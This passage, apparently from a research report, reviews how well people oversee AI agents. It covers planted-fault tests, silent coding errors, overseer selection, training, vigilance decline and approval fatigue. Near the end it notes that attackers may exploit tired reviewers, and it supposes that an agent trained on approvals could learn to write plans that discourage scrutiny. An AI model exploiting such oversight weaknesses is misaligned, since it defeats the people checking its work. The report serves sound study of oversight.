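These correlations are weak. A value of 0.18 means that test results account for about 3% of the variation in real detection rates. But real detection rates are noisy. A reader who examined 4,500 women over the three years would find about 35 cancers, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about six in either direction. The correlation between skill on the test and skill in practice is therefore probably stronger than 0.18.

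The test was more useful for identifying weak readers. In practice, the 56 readers who had scored far below their colleagues on at least one test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for everyone else, while recalling about as many women. The difference is real but modest, so a poor result justifies reviewing someone's work, but not dismissing them without that review.

The weak correlation for recalls may come from the test conditions. Recalling a healthy woman in the test causes her no worry and uses no clinic time, so the reader can be more cautious than usual. A payment reviewer who knows that the invoices aren't real might likewise stop every doubtful one, since no supplier will complain.

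*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* found a much stronger relationship among 41 readers, but for a different outcome, the change in a reader's real detection rate between two periods around their first test. Sensitivity in the test had a correlation of 0.69 with this change. Readers who correctly cleared more of the healthy test cases tended to improve less, with a correlation of −0.53. The test may therefore have picked out readers who were becoming more willing to call something suspicious, as well as those who were becoming more skilled.

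PERFORMS has also tried to reduce false alarms directly. In October 2021 it offered an optional set of cases that taught readers to recognise harmless features. The 317 readers who took this set and the ordinary tests before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. Fewer recalls are an improvement only if readers still find the cancers, so an examiner has to track both the recall rate and the cancer detection rate.

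### How well people catch AI agents' errors

Two small studies from 2026 measured how often people notice when an AI agent has made a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code contained an error that an automatic check caught, and in the remaining two, it contained a silent error, which the check missed. The instructions included a warning that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

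Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate rose from 28% to 51% after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They may have learned to check more carefully, or simply realised that the study was about hidden errors.

Results ranged from 8% for the hardest silent error to 75% for the easiest. A pass mark of 90% therefore means little unless the examiner says which errors the exam contains. Sixteen participants fixed one of their silent errors and missed the other, so a test with only one planted error would have given misleading results for many of them.

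Timing seemed to matter too. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, and the tasks differed between the two groups, although the difference in results remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the effect is real, noticing a planted fault could make a reviewer more alert for the next payment or two. In that case, the payment company should space its planted faults widely and irregularly.

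Asking overseers how well they did can't replace testing them. When participants missed a silent error and rated their confidence in the solution, they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent errors they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so a company shouldn't treat slow work as proof of care.

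In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues showed twelve employees of a large technology company the finished work of an agent that finds information on the web. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, using one of three displays. The table gives sensitivity and criterion calculated from the reported percentages, with every failure to accept a correct answer counted as a false alarm.

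| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The last row needs a correction, because *z* is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1. Caruso and colleagues use a common rule that replaces a rate of zero with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases. With 12 judgements of right answers, the false-alarm rate becomes 1/24, or about 4%.

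People recognised fewer wrong answers with the flowchart than with the linked text, but their sensitivity was about the same. The flowchart seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept answers. Several participants said they had trusted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The checklist appears to have improved sensitivity, but people made only 35 judgements with each display, and the tasks differed between displays, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier.

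Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the checklist and tested it with twelve participants. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company that judged the interface by speed and reviewer confidence would have concluded that oversight had improved.

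It was sometimes unclear what counted as an error. In an earlier part of the research, a participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". An examiner can't count hits and misses until someone has settled such cases. The payment company, for example, has to decide whether a payment that is two cents too high counts as a fault before it plants any.

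## Which abilities predict good oversight

A company that hires reviewers before seeing them work needs something it can measure, such as a degree, years of experience or a test score. There is little evidence on what to look for. In their framework for human oversight, Gaube and colleagues list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the questions researchers still need to answer.

Most experiments measure how well a person and an AI system perform together, which can be a poor guide to who catches errors. Someone who accepts every answer from an accurate AI system will get a good joint score without catching any errors.

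### Knowledge of the subject

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is one of the clearest tests of whether experts resist wrong advice. It asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays, to diagnose eight patients. Every X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong for two of the eight patients. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist. Human experts had written all of it, and the label made no clear difference to accuracy.

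| Diagnoses when the advice was wrong | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28% | 17% |
| One right | 44% | 41% |
| Neither right | 28% | 42% |

Expertise helped, but these shares imply that even radiologists made the right diagnosis in only about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with about 38% for the other doctors. A doctor had to reject the wrong advice to get the diagnosis right, so the experiment comes close to measuring error detection.

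The researchers call the doctors in the bottom row "susceptible". But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled on each case, luck alone would put 25% of them in the top row and 25% in the bottom row, which is close to what happened. The results give little reason to think some radiologists are reliably easier to mislead than others. None of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who was susceptible. But each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the researchers would have struggled to find such a trait even if it existed.

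*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which doctors received only correct advice. Radiologists again did better, with about twice the odds of a correct diagnosis. The experiment can't show who catches errors, because a doctor who copied all the advice would have had a perfect score.

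Dissanayake and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on people who oversee an AI agent. In their coding experiment, participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the agent's silent errors, intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The correlation between self-rated skill and errors fixed was 0.34. However, the experiment had only 36 participants, including six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.6. Participants also had to repair each error, so some of the skilled programmers' advantage may come from being better at writing code rather than at noticing faults.

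Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people, in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An AI model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at that task. Novices reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

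Anthropic measured whether sessions succeeded, not whether users caught the agent's errors. The expertise ratings are also partly circular, because the model rated users as more expert if they tended to correct the agent. Someone who happened to catch a mistake would get a higher rating and probably also have a more successful session.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so the payment company may gain little by holding out for the most senior accountant. People outside software occupations also reached verified success nearly as often as people in them (26% and 30% of sessions). Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce, and spots the case that the script handles wrongly. The payment company should probably look for someone who knows invoices and worry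 less about whether they can program.

### Being better than the AI system

Expertise might matter mainly relative to the AI system's own ability. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI system. Its measure, *g*, is roughly the difference between two averages, in standard deviations.

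On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI system (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (*g* = −0.54).

In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI system 73% of the time, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI system 73%, but together they reached 69%, lower than the AI system alone.

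Vaccaro and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. But they compared experiments, not individuals, so their results don't show that the most skilled person in a group makes the best use of the AI system. The type of participant made no significant difference, so the results showed no clear advantage for professionals.

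Most of those AI systems are now obsolete. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI system's performance alone. The encouraging part of the earlier result also looks weaker, because working with the AI system no longer gave a large improvement to people who were better than it.

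If an agent becomes better than its reviewer at reading invoices, more of the reviewer's disagreements with it will be mistakes. The reviewer can still help if they have information the agent lacks. For example, they can phone a supplier to ask whether it really changed banks. A company may therefore do better to give reviewers such information than to look for people who can outperform the agent at its task.

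### Experience with AI agents

Experienced users oversee agents differently from new ones. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

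People who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily catch more errors, because many interruptions happen for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The figures also don't show whether users' corrections were right.

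The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Someone who found the agent unreliable would probably have stopped using it long before then, so the share of sessions without approvals could rise even if nobody's habits changed.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with agents and the number of silent errors they fixed. The study was too small to rule one out, because with 36 participants, researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time. Even so, employers have no good evidence for preferring applicants who have used AI agents a lot.

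### When experience builds skill

Experience makes some people experts and leaves others merely confident. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can develop reliable intuition if their work has regular patterns and they get enough practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying people, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares have much less regularity to learn from, however many years they spend at it.

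An AI agent's work seems to follow some regular patterns. For example, one version of a payment agent may misread the same kind of smudged invoice each time, and a reviewer could learn to check for this. But that knowledge may become useless when the company replaces the agent. Fraudsters also change their methods on purpose.

The bigger problem is lopsided feedback. If the payment reviewer stops a sound payment, a colleague or an impatient supplier will soon tell them, but they may never hear about a faulty one they approved. With experience, they could therefore learn to stop fewer payments without getting better at spotting the faulty ones.

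Approving an agent's actions can also be too uneventful to teach much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that many do so by reflex. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has approved thousands of harmless commands has had little practice at recognising a dangerous one.

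Programmers often get better feedback than payment reviewers because faulty code may fail a test within seconds. They get no such feedback on errors the tests miss, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps people work with AI systems. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Those that gave feedback had somewhat better joint results, though the paper calls this finding tentative. When the AI system explained its advice, the person and the system together did better than either alone if the person received feedback, but worse than the better of the two if the person did not.

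An employer could use this to judge an applicant's experience. Five years of approving invoices probably taught an applicant more if the firm audited its approvals and told reviewers what they had missed. An interviewer could ask how the applicant found out about their mistakes in past jobs.

### Knowing about AI and knowing oneself

In the 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors who said they knew more about AI made more accurate diagnoses. Each extra point on the knowledge scale was associated with about one-third higher odds of a correct diagnosis. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so these doctors may just have been more willing to follow it. That willingness would lead to mistakes when the advice was wrong.

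Self-knowledge is a more appealing candidate, since people who overrate their own judgement might not check it. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions, saw advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time, and could then change their answers. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

People who overestimated their score ended up with 45% of their answers right, compared with 61% for those who estimated accurately and 72% for those who underestimated. When participants first chose the right answer and then saw wrong advice, those who overestimated themselves kept the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 41% for accurate estimators and 67% for underestimators. This measures one kind of error detection, although each person saw only about two pieces of wrong advice in six questions.

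These differences may be largely an artefact of how the researchers formed the groups. If everyone estimated that they got four out of six answers right, anyone who actually got two right would count as an overestimator and anyone who got five right as an underestimator. The groups would then differ in accuracy even if nobody had any insight into their own ability.

A fairer test is to group people by their first six questions and see how they do on the next six. He et al. report these figures for participants who took a short tutorial between the two sets.

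| Self-estimate on the first six questions | Accuracy, first six | Accuracy, next six | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice, first six | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice, next six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 73% | 55% | 72% | 30% |
| Too high | 46% | 51% | 29% | 52% |

The gap in accuracy almost disappeared, and people who had overestimated themselves became better than the others at resisting wrong advice. He and colleagues think the tutorial helped one group and made the other overconfident. That may be partly right, but people who score unusually well or badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, even without a tutorial. Either way, a company that rejected applicants for overestimating themselves on one short test could be rejecting people who had an unlucky day.

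Working with AI may also make it harder for people to judge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites work by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues on a "disconnect" between how well people perform with AI and how well they judge that performance.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that one kind of self-report is somewhat informative. People rated their own checking as more thorough on tasks where they caught a silent error than on tasks where they missed one (4.1 versus 3.5 out of 5). Among the 16 participants who caught one error and missed another, the difference was 0.9 points. But participants who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than those who gave themselves low ones. Asking applicants how thorough they are would therefore be pointless, but asking reviewers at the end of a shift whether they had been less thorough than usual could help the company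 decide which payments to recheck.

### Understanding what the AI system knows

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. People who are good at this tend to do well in human teams, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tested whether they also do well when working with AI.

One study analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two chatbots based on models from 2024. Participants got 55.5% right alone, and working with a chatbot raised this by 16 or 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The people who did best alone weren't always the ones who did best with AI, as the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34.

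To measure perspective-taking, the researchers had an AI model score participants' messages for signs that they had considered what information the chatbot had and what it could do. Participants with higher scores tended to perform better with the chatbot, but the scores had no clear link to how well they performed alone. Perspective-taking could therefore explain part of the difference between the two abilities, but clear and detailed messages tend to get better replies whether or not the writer considered the chatbot's perspective. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for message length and readability, and acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

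They also measured only joint performance, in conversations where people could ask questions and try again. The payment reviewer's job is more like receiving one-way advice, which Riedl and Weidmann examined in a second set of data. In those experiments, 1,621 people answered questions either alone or after seeing an AI system's recommendation and explanation. On every question the AI system got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone.

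In some of these tasks, people differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI system as in how good their own judgement was. This makes joint scores risky for hiring, because the same deferential applicant will look good in a test with an accurate AI system and bad in a test with a poor one.

Perspective-taking could help an overseer. A reviewer who asks what the agent couldn't have known from an invoice might remember that the supplier complained by phone about a delivery. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who think this way catch more errors.

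### Reasoning style and attention

No study seems to have given people a standard test of reasoning style or sustained attention and then counted how many of an AI agent's errors they caught. The closest evidence comes from what successful overseers do.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how participants checked the agent's code in the 71 tasks with silent errors. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic test, so few of the failures came from not checking. The kind of checking mattered much more. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to "check" its work, and fixed one error. In 40 tasks, they tested for something specific that could go wrong given the requirements, and fixed 26.

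In one task, the agent had to write a program that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the error but didn't recognise what it meant.

The useful ability here seems to be imagining how an output could be wrong and finding a check that would reveal it. A company could test this in an interview by giving applicants a payment proposal and asking them for three ways it might be faulty and how they would check each one. But Dissanayake and colleagues observed this behaviour during the task and didn't measure an ability beforehand to predict who would do well.

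The researchers recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but could not reliably tell from these whether someone would catch an error. Participants spent more of their time not typing when they fixed an error (62%) than when they missed one (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Four of the six tasks contained an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about who can stay alert through a day when almost everything is correct. Staying alert in those conditions is much of the payment reviewer's job, so the lack of research on sustained attention is a serious gap.

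### What a modest predictor buys

Even a weak predictor can be worth using if a company has plenty of applicants. When scores and performance both follow bell curves, the expected gain from selection is

gain in average performance = *r* × average score of those hired

where *r* is the correlation between the score and later performance, and both the gain and the scores are in standard deviations from the applicants' average. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the middle. With a correlation of 0.3, hiring the top fifth therefore raises average performance by 0.3 × 1.40, or 0.42 standard deviations.

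| Correlation | Hire the top half | Hire the top fifth | Hire the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

If applicants would catch 70% of faults on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.42 standard deviations would raise that to about 74%. In 10,000 payments containing 50 faults, the reviewer would stop about 37 faults instead of 35. If each missed fault costs €2,000, this would save about €4,200 over roughly two months' work, which could more than cover the cost of testing five applicants.

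The same calculation shows that a high score doesn't guarantee good performance. With a correlation of 0.3, about a third of the people hired from the top fifth would perform below the average applicant, and the company would still miss about 13 faults in every 10,000 payments.

These gains assume that the correlation holds for catching faults. A test that predicts joint performance might select people who agree with the agent, so the company could be paying for a test that makes its oversight worse.

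### How the predictors compare

The table is ordered from stronger to weaker evidence. It includes tests with planted faults because airports and breast-screening programmes have compared results on these tests with performance in real work.

| Predictor | Main evidence | Did researchers measure error detection? | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Radiologists resisted wrong advice more often than other doctors did (Gaube and colleagues); better programmers fixed more silent errors (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Yes | Require a working knowledge, but don't assume that experts are safe |
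| Score on a test with planted faults | Modest links with real detection among airport screeners and mammogram readers | Yes, but not for AI agents | Promising, especially for finding weak performers |
| Being better than the AI system | Gains in the 2024 review (Vaccaro and colleagues), but weaker signs for generative AI (Vaccaro and colleagues) | No, joint performance | Useful for deciding which tasks need a person |
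| Perspective-taking | Better results with a chatbot but not alone (Riedl and Weidmann) | No, joint performance | Worth testing |
| Accurate self-assessment | Large differences that didn't last into the next six questions (He and colleagues) | Partly | Don't select on it |
| Experience with agents | Different habits (Anthropic), but no clear link with errors fixed (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Yes, in one small study | Don't select on it |
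| Knowledge of AI | Better diagnoses when all the advice was correct (Gaube and colleagues) | No | Unknown |
| Reasoning style and sustained attention | No direct test | No | Unknown |

Scores on written exams in the subject may be among the best predictors of good oversight, since hospital doctors with high exam scores had fewer patient deaths. But nobody seems to have tested whether people with higher scores catch more AI errors.

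### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could compare all these predictors by testing applicants and then counting how many planted faults those hired catch on the job. Every applicant would take the same tests, covering knowledge of invoices, reasoning, sustained attention, perspective-taking and a short queue with planted faults. The company would then hire without looking at the scores, because hiring only high scorers would create the same range restriction that makes the air traffic controllers' aptitude test hard to judge.

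Supervisors should not know the reviewers' scores either, because they may give easier work or more help to people they expect to do well. Over the following months, software would add several kinds of faults at random to each reviewer's ordinary queue and block any faulty payment the reviewer approved. The researchers would record false alarms as well as hits.

The study would need many more people than most experiments on AI oversight have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 reviewers if they could measure each one's performance perfectly. In practice, luck affects the measurements and weakens the observed correlation. If planted invoices measure performance about as reliably as planted images do at airports, then with 29 faults per reviewer a correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.18, and the study would need around 250 reviewers.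 With 125 faults per reviewer, it would need about 120.

If 1% of payments contained a planted fault, a reviewer checking 30 payments an hour would see 125 faults in ten or eleven weeks of full-time work. Few companies employ 120 people to approve an agent's payments, so several would have to use the same tests and pool their results. They would also have to agree on which faults to plant, because reviewers at a company that planted only easy-to-spot duplicate payments would all score well.

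The researchers should then check the best predictors on a new group of reviewers, because with so many tests, one or two could appear to work by chance. They should also follow the original group after a company replaces its agent. If the same people remain good at catching faults, employers could look for a general ability to oversee agents. If the ranking changes completely, employers would need a new test for each new agent.

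## What training changes, and how skill and attention fade

A payment reviewer who catches 90% of planted faults in January may catch fewer in June, or at the end of the same afternoon. Training can raise this rate, while monotony and lack of practice can lower it. How often a company should renew a reviewer's permission depends on how large these effects are and how quickly they appear.

### Warning people about failures or letting them experience some

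Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, even in experts. However, experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin suggest that one kind of training can reduce it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied 24 engineering students running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check its work by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, and it handled nine faults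 correctly before it missed one.

| Error in the test | Students who had only heard the warning | Students who had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most students who had only heard the warning overlooked the first fault the system missed, but they did almost as well as the others on the next one. They seem to have learned from a single real failure what the others had learned in training. If an employer relied on real failures to train its overseers, somebody would have to suffer the consequences of the first one.

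Students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely when the aid reported nothing, but they were no more sceptical of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite pattern. Wrong diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. A payment reviewer therefore needs practice with both bad recommendations and suspicious invoices that the agent doesn't flag.

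The 2008 groups had only about a dozen students each. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students, again after warning all of them to cross-check. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure made no clear difference.

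Even the 9 in 44 (about 20%) is far below the 74% in the earlier experiment. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a skills test, and the students whose checking they analysed looked at over 90% of the relevant information, compared with about 60% in 2008. The experiments also differed in other ways, but a thorough checking routine may matter as much as the memory of a failure.

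People can open the right information and still miss an error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had looked at everything they needed to refute it, and 4 of those seem to have taken in little of what they saw. So a log showing that a reviewer opened an invoice doesn't prove that they read it.

These experiments compared a warning with a warning plus experience, so they can't show whether a warning is better than no warning. They also lasted only hours. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after an early failure, then slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, so a reviewer who sees no failures for months might lose much of the benefit of the experience.

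### Training people to be too suspicious

Overseers can also make results worse by rejecting good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about highly reliable decision aids. It suggests that people override such systems because they want to contribute, underestimate the system's accuracy and trust human judgement more.

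Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. A doctor corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes but also wrongly changes 15 of its correct readings. The doctor has caught half the errors, but the number of correct readings has fallen from 80 to 75.

A payment reviewer can tolerate some false alarms, since a missed fraud does far more harm than a short delay. But training only on faulty payments could teach reviewers to stop almost everything. In-Mind recommends that AI systems tell users which kinds of case they handle well and which are difficult for them. A trainer can teach the same thing by mixing faulty payments with sound ones that look odd, such as a payment made after a genuine change of bank details.

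### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains why a regulator would struggle to show that a provider had failed to do so.

Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves that someone lacked it. A recruiter who catches 90% of a hiring tool's bad suggestions still approves the other 10%. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and recreating the recruiter's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive.

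A regulator also needs to know what the right decision was. Suppose the tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a common fairness test that requires at least 80%. The employer may still consider the selection fair, since the gap is one person, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. If people can't agree on whether the recruiter should have intervened, it is hard to show that automation bias stopped the recruiter from doing so.

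The Act also gives the explicit duty to the provider, although the employer controls the recruiter's workload, training and time. A provider might only put a notice in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that work, and that employers should share the duty. For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions, including time stamps showing how quickly people made decisions.

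The Berlin experiments support the concern about notices, since every student who followed a wrong diagnosis had received a warning. The forced errors that Spain's AI agency recommends would give a regulator better evidence, at least for faults with an agreed right answer, because they would provide many decisions to examine and the regulator would know which were wrong.

### How attention fades within a shift

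In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for occasional brief targets detected fewer of them after the first half hour. This decline, called the "vigilance decrement", is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, though researchers still disagree about its cause. The decrement typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites an earlier finding that detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work.

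*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Many early studies found that people became more reluctant to report a target but remained just as able to recognise one. In a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found that the ability to recognise targets usually declined too, with an average effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate point out that both patterns could arise if people stop looking part of the time.

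Suppose the payment reviewer normally stops 90% of faulty payments and 5% of sound ones, but late in the shift approves one payment in five without looking. They now stop 72% of faulty payments and 4% of sound ones. Sensitivity (*d*′) falls from 2.93 to 2.33, and the criterion (*c*) rises from 0.18 to 0.58. The reviewer appears less skilled and more reluctant to stop payments, although they judge the payments they read as well as before. A manager who saw only these figures might send the reviewer for training when they needed a break.

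Laboratory results may overstate how much attention fades in this job. Many experiments use targets that appear only briefly, whereas an invoice stays on the screen. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal remains in view. A bored reviewer can still stop reading, and may rush to get through the queue.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decrement. An employer should therefore schedule breaks and not rely on reminders to concentrate.

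### Approval fatigue

Overseers who face a long stream of mostly harmless requests may gradually stop examining what they approve, a problem known as "approval fatigue". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify it as a core weakness of asking for approval of each action. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it, for example by wearing reviewers down before a harmful request arrives.

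More requests can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who sees five requests with one who sees hundreds and approves a malicious action buried among them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 300 actions, one of which is harmful. A filter sends the five riskiest to a reviewer and includes the harmful one 80% of the time. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions they see, so the filter and reviewer together stop the harmful action 72% of the time. A reviewer who must approve all 300 actions will always see the harmful one, but this is safer only if they still catch it more than 72% of the time when tired.

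The weak point in this argument is that how quickly a reviewer's detection rate falls with each extra request is much less clear than whether reviewers tire at all. A rising approval rate isn't enough to show the decline, because the agent may have improved. The company could measure it by planting faults throughout a long queue and comparing reviewers' detection rates early and late.

Several agents working together can make the problem worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more activity than people can review, and notes that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong. Approvals from tired reviewers may also affect the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success in training, the system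 may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage scrutiny. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

### How skill fades over months

A break can restore attention but not a skill that someone has stopped practising. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

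*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of several aids. But an experiment can't show what happens over months or years of ordinary work.

Colonoscopy is a more realistic case. Doctors search the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. If doctors come to depend on the marks, they may find fewer growths without them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, investigated this at several centres. Gaube and colleagues cite the study in their framework for oversight.

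The study was observational, so it can't establish that exposure to AI changed the doctors' performance. Detection rates also depend on who the patients are. If doctors use AI for the patients they consider most likely to have growths, they will find fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill hasn't changed. A heavier workload could also lower the rate. Researchers could rule out more of these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to keep doing part of their work without AI.

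Even proof that doctors had become less skilled at working without AI wouldn't directly show that they had become worse at catching the AI system's mistakes. The two are probably related, since people who know more about a subject tend to catch more errors. But a doctor could become slower at searching an image without AI and still recognise a false mark made by the system.

The payment company could measure the loss of skill more directly. Before it introduces the agent, it could have reviewers check old invoices with planted faults and no recommendations, then repeat the test every few months with different invoices of similar difficulty. A fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80% would be easy to miss in one person, because the company would need about 200 planted faults in each test for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing ten reviewers on 20 faults each would be enough, but the result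 would show the average loss and not whose skill had faded.

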